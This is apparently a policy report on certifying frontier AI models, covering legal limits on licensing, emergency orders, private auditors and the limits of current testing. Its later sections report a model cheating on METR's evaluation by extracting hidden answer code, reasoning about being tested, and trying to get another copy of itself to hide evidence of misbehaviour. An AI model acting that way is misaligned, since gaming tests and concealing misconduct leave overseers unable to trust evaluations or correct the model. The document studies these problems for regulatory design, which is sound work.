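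Mark and Scher think approval regulation could survive even if models are speech. A test of whether Heron escapes its network doesn't depend on the opinions Heron expresses, so a court might treat it as content-neutral and require only a substantial link to an important public interest. A test of whether Heron explains how to make a dangerous virus depends on the content of its answers, and would probably face strict scrutiny. The Court has upheld a restriction under demanding review before, in 2010, when it let the government ban Americans from training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. But a certifier that refused to approve Heron because it criticized the President would almost certainly lose in court.

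Courts also expect four safeguards when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Approval regulation can easily include the first three. The fourth is harder to include because the burden usually falls on the applicant, as when a company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe. A statute could require Aldgate to submit the evidence on Heron. If the certifier then refused to certify the model, the statute could require it to defend the refusal in court by explaining which danger the evidence had left open.

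One of the weakest powers in the table is already being challenged in court. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is contesting a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the state is forcing it to speak. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and in July the case was before an appeals court, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. If the judges apply strict scrutiny, other disclosure laws could be struck down too. A duty to give Heron's test results to the certifier in confidence would probably be legally safer than a duty to publish them.

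### Who may sign in Europe?

The EU has its own limit on delegation, which comes from a 1958 ruling by the court of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner. The Community's executive had let two private-law bodies run a scheme of levies and subsidies for scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it was charged. The court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks, subject to strict supervision, but not wide discretion over economic policy.

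The court relaxed this limit in 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, can ban short selling (a bet that a share price will fall) when markets are in danger. Britain, then a member, argued that this power gave the agency too much discretion. The court upheld it because EU law defined the conditions for using it, required the agency to consult others and made each ban temporary.

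These rulings help explain why EASA can sign aircraft certificates, which rest on detailed rules, while the EMA leaves drug approvals to the European Commission, since weighing a drug's benefits against its risks takes more judgment. The AI Office does not face this problem because it is part of the Commission.

If the EU created a separate agency for AI, that agency could probably certify that Heron's breakout rate was below 1%. It would have a weaker claim to decide whether Heron's benefits to society outweighed the risk of a catastrophe. It would be safest for the agency to publish its finding and the Commission to sign the decision.

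### Keeping the numbers up to date

EU lawmakers foresaw that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would become outdated. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can change it through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission consults national experts and publishes its text. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

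The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the computing threshold if that model is as capable as those above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This covers dangerous smaller models that the threshold misses.

But a body with the power to update a rule may not use it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to revise it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would free some developers from their duties, while keeping it would make the AI Office supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier.

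An American agency would normally change such a number through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them in the final rule. Mark and Scher count 210 to 240 days of delay in this process, excluding the time the certifier's staff would need to write the documents. The White House budget office may take 90 days to review an important draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may then take another 90 days to review the final version. In practice, rulemaking takes much longer. In 2009, Congress's audit office found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, and one had taken nearly 14.

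Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", for example in an emergency. In 2003, the government used this exception to adopt rules for revoking the licences of pilots it considered security threats. An appeals court accepted its reason, even though more than a year had passed since the attacks of September 2001. But courts read the exception narrowly, and a certifier that invoked it every few months would soon lose in court. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from White House review, which could save 180 days and keep the public's chance to comment.

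Congress cannot copy the European procedure unchanged, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress may not veto an agency's decision. To overturn a rule, both chambers must pass a resolution, and either the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Congress could still copy the power to designate a single model. The certifier would then give Aldgate notice and a hearing about Heron instead of changing the threshold for everyone.

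### Emergency orders

Because an emergency order takes effect at once, its safeguards have to apply quickly afterwards. Existing regulators differ considerably in how they provide them.

| | FDA, suspending a drug | FAA, suspending a certificate | EU securities agency, banning short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent hazard to public health | Emergency affecting air safety | Threat to markets across borders that national regulators have not dealt with |
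| Duration | No fixed limit | Appeal board must decide within 60 days | Lapses after three months unless renewed |
| Hearing | Expedited, after the suspension | Challenge within 48 hours; ruling on the emergency within five days | None required beforehand |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court | Separate safety board, then federal appeals court | EU courts |

Only the Health Secretary can suspend a drug in this way, and the law forbids delegating the decision. The power was meant for exceptional cases and has rarely been used. It was first used in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused fatal build-ups of lactic acid. A certifier would need its emergency power more often, because attackers may find a new way to misuse a model at any time.

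The FAA's procedure is a better model for AI. The appeal board first rules on whether there is an emergency and leaves the merits for later. In Heron's case, the certifier could order Aldgate on Friday to switch off one tool. Aldgate would have until Sunday to object, and an outside panel would rule by the following Friday. If the panel found no emergency, the tool would come back on while the argument about Heron's safety continued.

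The trigger needs the most careful drafting. A certifier that had to prove Heron had already caused serious harm would usually act too late, while one that needed only a "concern" could suspend almost any model. A reasonable rule would require a written finding that named the danger, cited a test result or incident, and explained why a narrower order would not be enough. The June 2026 order against Anthropic met none of these conditions in public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that the government had not published the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not required to.

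The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away property, although in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a later version of Mark and Scher's paper, advises lawmakers to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If the developer acquires that interest on certification, Aldgate would have a stronger claim to a hearing when the certifier suspends Heron than when it refuses a first application. Legion's lawsuit raises a further difficulty, because a suspension also harms customers. The panel could accept written evidence from customers without giving each one a right to appeal.

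### Should the certifier's powers expire?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is attractive for AI because a statute passed in 2027 will probably contain mistakes that are plain by 2032. Legislators who doubt that frontier models are dangerous may also accept a five-year experiment when they would reject a permanent agency.

The promised review is often perfunctory. When 16 surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent. Powers can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the programme expired that month. Its inspectors lost their authority, and Congress had still not restored it more than a year later.

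A known end date also gives the certifier's opponents a reason to wait. If approval regulation ended on 31 December 2031, Aldgate could finish Heron's successor that autumn and release it on 1 January without a certificate. As the date approached, experienced examiners would look for safer jobs, and a company facing a penalty would have good reason to delay the case.

Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset clause by reviewing the certifier's ordinary powers on a schedule and letting them continue by default. The European Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member governments object, and the Commission must first report on its use. Congress cannot give one chamber such a veto, but it could require an independent review and a vote in the fourth year while leaving the ordinary powers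 in force. A sunset makes more sense for the power to halt training, which has the least track record and would do the most damage if officials misused it. Any existing order should stay in force after that power expires, or a developer could escape it by waiting.

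## What happens when certification is handed to companies or private auditors?

Regulators delegate certification because they are short of staff and the people who understand a new product best usually work for its maker. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all of the agency's certification work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. An AI certifier would have the same problems from its first day. If Heron is unusually good at breaking into networks, the few engineers who know how to bring out that skill probably work at Aldgate.

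American aviation relies on the manufacturer's own employees as delegated assessors. European law on medical devices relies on outside firms that the manufacturer hires.

### Boeing employees who sign for the FAA

Congress has let the government delegate aircraft certification work to private individuals since 1950. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, and these engineers reported their findings directly to the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates to a company instead. The company writes a manual setting out what its "unit members" may approve, how it will choose them and how it will protect them from pressure. Once the FAA accepts the manual, unit members can determine, on the agency's behalf, that part of a design meets a rule. The FAA still issues the type certificate.

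Boeing received its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2009. It paid and promoted the employees who acted for the FAA under the ODA and, until Congress changed the law in 2020, largely chose them too. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these employees. On each project, the FAA decides which findings to keep for itself, and it can take back any it has delegated. But its staff can choose well only if they know enough about the design to see which findings matter.

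### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a rival aircraft with more efficient engines. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In March 2016, after test flights, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful.

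| | Early MCAS | MCAS as sold |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | Sharp manoeuvres at high speed | Low speeds as well |
| What triggered it | A sensor for the angle of the nose to the airflow, plus a measure of g-force | The angle sensor alone |
| Largest movement of the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down.

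The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change to MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not, and neither did the officials who set pilot training requirements. On the day Boeing approved the stronger version, its chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, so most pilots had never heard of MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

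Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the project. By November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans, and Boeing's unit members approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS. In 2015 one of them had asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Several also knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House transportation committee found no evidence that any unit member told the FAA about the test.

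The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how to respond to such a failure but let the MAX keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

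A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as one complete function in its documents to the FAA. The FAA therefore knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's assessment independently. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members, the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee's final report of September 2020 cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the unit members who responded had felt such pressure.

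A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary disagreed with part of this diagnosis, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not necessarily have made it safer. Delegation was not the only problem. The House committee also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers, who had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against engine fragments. The FAA had not delegated that decision, and it still gave way to Boeing. But delegation made the MCAS error much harder to catch, because the people with the relevant evidence worked for the company that wanted the certificate.

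### What the FAA took back, and what it has returned

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve or reject each new unit member at airliner manufacturers. It also required companies to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and set fines for managers who pressure unit members. The most useful rule for a new technology bars the FAA from delegating findings about a new critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. This rule would have made the FAA examine the four-second assumption itself.

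Congress did not change who employs the unit members. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence unit members' salaries and layoff rankings.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets and closed it without refitting four bolts. This was a production fault, so better supervision of design approvals would not have prevented it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and faulted the FAA for missing repeated problems with Boeing's records of removed parts. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, admitted that the agency had been "too hands off" and relied too much on auditing paperwork.

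The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issue the rest. This is a sensible way to restore trust, because the FAA can compare the faults its inspectors and Boeing's employees find on the same production line. An AI certifier could similarly let Aldgate's staff test every second version of Heron and test the others itself.

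### Breast implants and the hired inspector

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has approved. The company chooses the notified body and pays it.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its private auditor, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP's quality controls from 1997 and inspected the factory repeatedly. TÜV announced its visits, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records of its purchase. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors discovered the fraud. By then at least 300,000 women had PIP implants.

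TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts have nevertheless found TÜV negligent.

Reporters had meanwhile shown that manufacturers could shop around for approval. In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled, and found a notified body prepared to approve it.

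The EU's stricter rules for medical devices took full effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, test samples, and rotate their inspectors. Experts from the Commission and other member countries help to assess each notified body before a national authority authorizes it. Only about 20 firms had qualified when the rules took effect, and the resulting queues were so long that in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for existing devices. A country that set high standards for AI auditors before enough of them existed could also have to choose between long waits for certification and temporarily waiving its requirements.

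### The Gujarat experiment

The PIP case suggests that an inspector hired by the company may miss fraud, but one case cannot show how often that happens or what would help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied both questions in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013.

Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. The economists took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new arrangement for two years:

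1. The regulator's partners assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
3. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step called back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly when the factory did not pay them, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

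Factories in the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters accounted for most of the drop, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator that could close them down.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Back-checking also works better for smoke measurements than for AI tests. Suppose Heron's true breakout rate is 3%. An honest examiner who runs Heron 100 times has about a 5% chance of seeing no breakouts at all, and could easily see six. One mismatch between the auditor and the back-check would therefore be weak evidence that the auditor was dishonest. A certifier would have to look for auditors whose results were too favourable across many tests.

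### Public or private examiners for AI?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, to work out who should examine advanced AI. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and a failure could hurt outsiders. On that basis, a public body should test whether Heron can attack a power network, because the examiners would need access to Heron's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could examine Aldgate's management and security, and run standard benchmarks.

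By one very rough estimate, a country like the United States would need hundreds of public examiners, perhaps up to a dozen for a single threat. The estimate is based on other regulators' staff, scaled to the size of the AI industry. Scaling from medical device regulation gives 100 to 200 people, while scaling from the regulation of cybersecurity at nuclear plants gives 1,250 to 2,000.

The study also describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the auditing works. It lists aviation among the systems in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. That is formally true, but FAA engineers barely knew what MCAS did.

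In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose relying mainly on private auditors and define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level for every frontier developer. It involves a small team testing a model for a few weeks, mostly with the kind of access customers have, and largely trusting what the company tells it. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. These auditors could catch Aldgate reporting only its best results, but probably not a secret training run. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet.

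One loose estimate is that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Developers could easily afford this, but auditors could become dependent on their fees. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the five frontier developers would exceed both thresholds, because at least one of them would have to supply 20% or more of its fees.

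Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. For audits at the third level and above, someone other than the company would have to pay. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Several of the authors work for organisations that already test AI models and could earn money from such audits, although the proposed safeguards would also constrain those organisations.

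### Illinois requires audits, California supervises auditors

Illinois passed the first American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar idea (DLA Piper, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor each year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following a safety plan that the developer wrote itself. The lead auditor must sign the report.

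Aldgate must give the auditor all "materials" that are reasonably necessary. It could argue that the word covers documents but not Heron itself, so the auditor might never run a test. Aldgate can also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It must publish the report within 30 days, but it may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state receives the redacted version too. Aldgate faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time it skips the audit. The act does not license auditors or penalize careless ones, and Aldgate could replace a strict auditor the following year.

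California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls this a first-in-the-nation framework, but no developer has to use it (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). According to Pillsbury, an earlier version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. In the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence that a court may consider. This change gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but it also stops lenient IVOs from selling protection from victims' claims.

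The companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, only those on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier drafts, one of which also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could join the client soon after the audit ends.

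| Scheme | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | What access does the auditor get? | Who can revoke its licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues (proposal) | Public body tests the gravest risks itself or appoints specialists; a private market covers the rest | Public budget and industry fees | Deep access for public examiners, including the model's internals | Public overseer |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Mostly the developer at first; independent selection at the highest level | Developer at first; someone else at the two highest levels | From customer-style access up to everything | New oversight body |
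| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Nobody; it needs no licence |
| California SB 813 | Left open; normally the developer | Developer may pay | Whatever the contract allows | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Left open; normally the developer | Developer may pay | Whatever the contract allows | Government Operations Agency, after notice; it refers licensed accountants to their own board |

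Illinois requires developers to be audited but does not supervise the firms that do the audits. California does supervise such firms, but developers don't have to hire one. Neither state assigns auditors to developers or repeats the auditors' tests.

Both may also struggle to find enough auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Supervision also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register, not much less than CAISI's entire budget.

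### May a private body have the last word?

The US Constitution limits how much federal power Congress may give to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law because the producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal agency had to approve them. A private body may therefore help a regulator, as long as the regulator stays in charge.

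The Court applied the same idea in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. A private company calculates how much money the programme needs, but the justices accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

The law is less settled on how closely the agency must supervise. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. An appeals court objected that the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules, so Congress gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court objected to the authority's enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld the revised law, one before that ruling and one soon after. The Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in June 2025.

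Aviation law offers a safe pattern. The FAA can delegate even the issuing of certificates, but it can withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason, and anyone affected by a private person's decision can ask the agency to reconsider. A federal AI law could likewise let a private auditor test Heron and recommend refusing certification. If the auditor's refusal were final, Aldgate would have a strong case against the law, especially if the auditor had ties to a rival developer. These limits apply to federal law, while state constitutions have their own rules. Neither California nor Illinois gives auditors power to block a model.

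### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The best evidence supports having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, and then repeating some of the tests. The Gujarat study is the only randomised experiment described here, but other studies agree with it. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when they had audited the same factory before. The finding about repeat audits supports the EU's rule on rotation.

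A competitive market does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Drivers whose cars failed tended to go elsewhere the next time. AI developers could likewise switch auditors after a failed audit, so competition among IVOs may not raise standards by itself.

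Reasonable evidence supports inspecting the auditors. Some countries let the American accounting board inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses and warned that a client might fail. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Brundage and colleagues also cite research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign, as Illinois will require.

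Both states rely most on a ban on fees that depend on the result, but this addresses only the crudest form of corruption. Even without a bonus, an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to report a favourable reading, because he could lose next year's contract over an unfavourable one. Licensing was not enough either, since Gujarat had licensed the auditors who were filing false reports. Surprise visits might well have exposed PIP much sooner, but that is only one case. Waiting periods before an auditor may join a client are sensible, though there is little direct evidence of their effect.

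Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat arrangement without a new funding source. Its law already lets a state agency charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the scheme. The agency could add the auditors' fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself. At $1 million per audit, five audits and one full back-check would cost $6 million a year. Random assignment would be harder to arrange than the funding because it requires several competent auditors with no ties to the developer, and there may not be enough by 2028.

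## Can a body certify models while the science of testing them is immature?

A certifier could already make narrow findings about a frontier model, but no existing test can show that a model is safe for millions of people to use as they like. A law that required such proof would keep every new model off the market, but the certifier would approve nearly every model if the law accepted whatever tests happen to exist.

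### What a certificate would have to claim

A useful certificate for the model Heron would specify the version and its safeguards, a harm, a maximum rate for that harm, and the conditions of use. For example, the certifier might find that Heron, with its filters on, breaks out of its network in no more than 1% of tasks when hospital engineers use it. If the examiners cannot measure one of these parts, the certificate covers less than it seems to.

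Some of the gravest dangers have no agreed measure. Khan finds that OpenAI's June proposal depends on tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), although neither has an accepted measure. Even tests of skill with cyberattacks or biological weapons lack agreed methods. The proposal would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would test. The proposal also makes several duties depend on "severe risk" without defining the term.

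### One model, several scores

Test results from 2026 show how much a score can depend on the examiner's choices. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating.

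| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

If the law required special approval for any model with a horizon above a hypothetical limit of 24 hours, Sol would fall below the limit on the first method and above it on the other two. Even on the first method, Sol could be on either side of the limit, because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. The upper end of the interval in the second row is more than five years of full-time work.

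METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable judgement by experts, but a certifier that refused Heron on similar grounds would have few measurements to show a judge. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block some conclusions. It says OpenAI's review changed none of them, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

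The software around a model can change its score even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to a test. That harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other one.

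Both figures are correct. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% from the other harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one.

The same problem would arise in a test of hacking skill, even though ARC-AGI-3 itself does not measure danger. An examiner looking for dangerous abilities should use the strongest harness that an attacker could plausibly build. But someone may build a better one a month after Heron is certified, without changing the model's weights. The change can be small, as in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A certificate for Heron would therefore have to cover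 its harness, and Aldgate would have to return to the certifying body when it changed a setting that mattered.

### When the test is a human trial

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

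Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The first rate was 0.79 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues then pooled results from all five laboratory tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore likely, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users. But a certifier would want to know whether Heron doubles the number of novices who succeed. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% needs about 320 people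 in each group, four times as many as this one had.

Such trials are also slow. The results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, and the companies have since replaced the models. Aldgate could be selling Heron's successor before the results of a trial of Heron appeared.

The trial also shows the danger of relying on cheaper tests. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, yet novices with access to the models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that safety benchmarks do not indicate how models perform after release, so regulators cannot use them as they use crash tests for cars. The biology trial supports this criticism, but it does not support giving up on all testing before release, since it was itself such a test and ruled out some large effects.

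### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. METR found that Sol often reasoned about the environment it was being evaluated in. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour OpenAI had caught was fairly obvious. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because examiners would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

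Suppose that, before any tests, the certifier believes there is a 70% chance that Heron is safe, a 20% chance that it is dangerous in a way that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous but behaves well in tests. Heron then passes every test. This rules out the second possibility, so the probability that Heron is dangerous falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 out of the remaining 80). More testing of the same sort will not reduce it further, because the only remaining danger is the kind that these tests miss. In the earlier example with $1 billion of possible harm, the certifier should approve Heron only if this probability is below about 9%, so it should still refuse.

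### How much can clean trials prove?

Even if models never recognised tests, rare failures would be hard to rule out. If Heron fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, the value that makes this chance 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
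|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and Heron might never fail. But after 3,000 trials without a failure, a certifier could not honestly promise fewer than 10,000 failures a day.

Even the modest 1% limit on breakouts takes many test runs to verify. After 100 clean runs, a breakout rate of 3% is still plausible, so the certifier needs about 300 clean runs to be confident that the rate is below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would get through 300 runs without a breakout only 22% of the time. With 1,700 runs, the certifier could allow up to ten breakouts with the same confidence, and this model would pass about three times in four.

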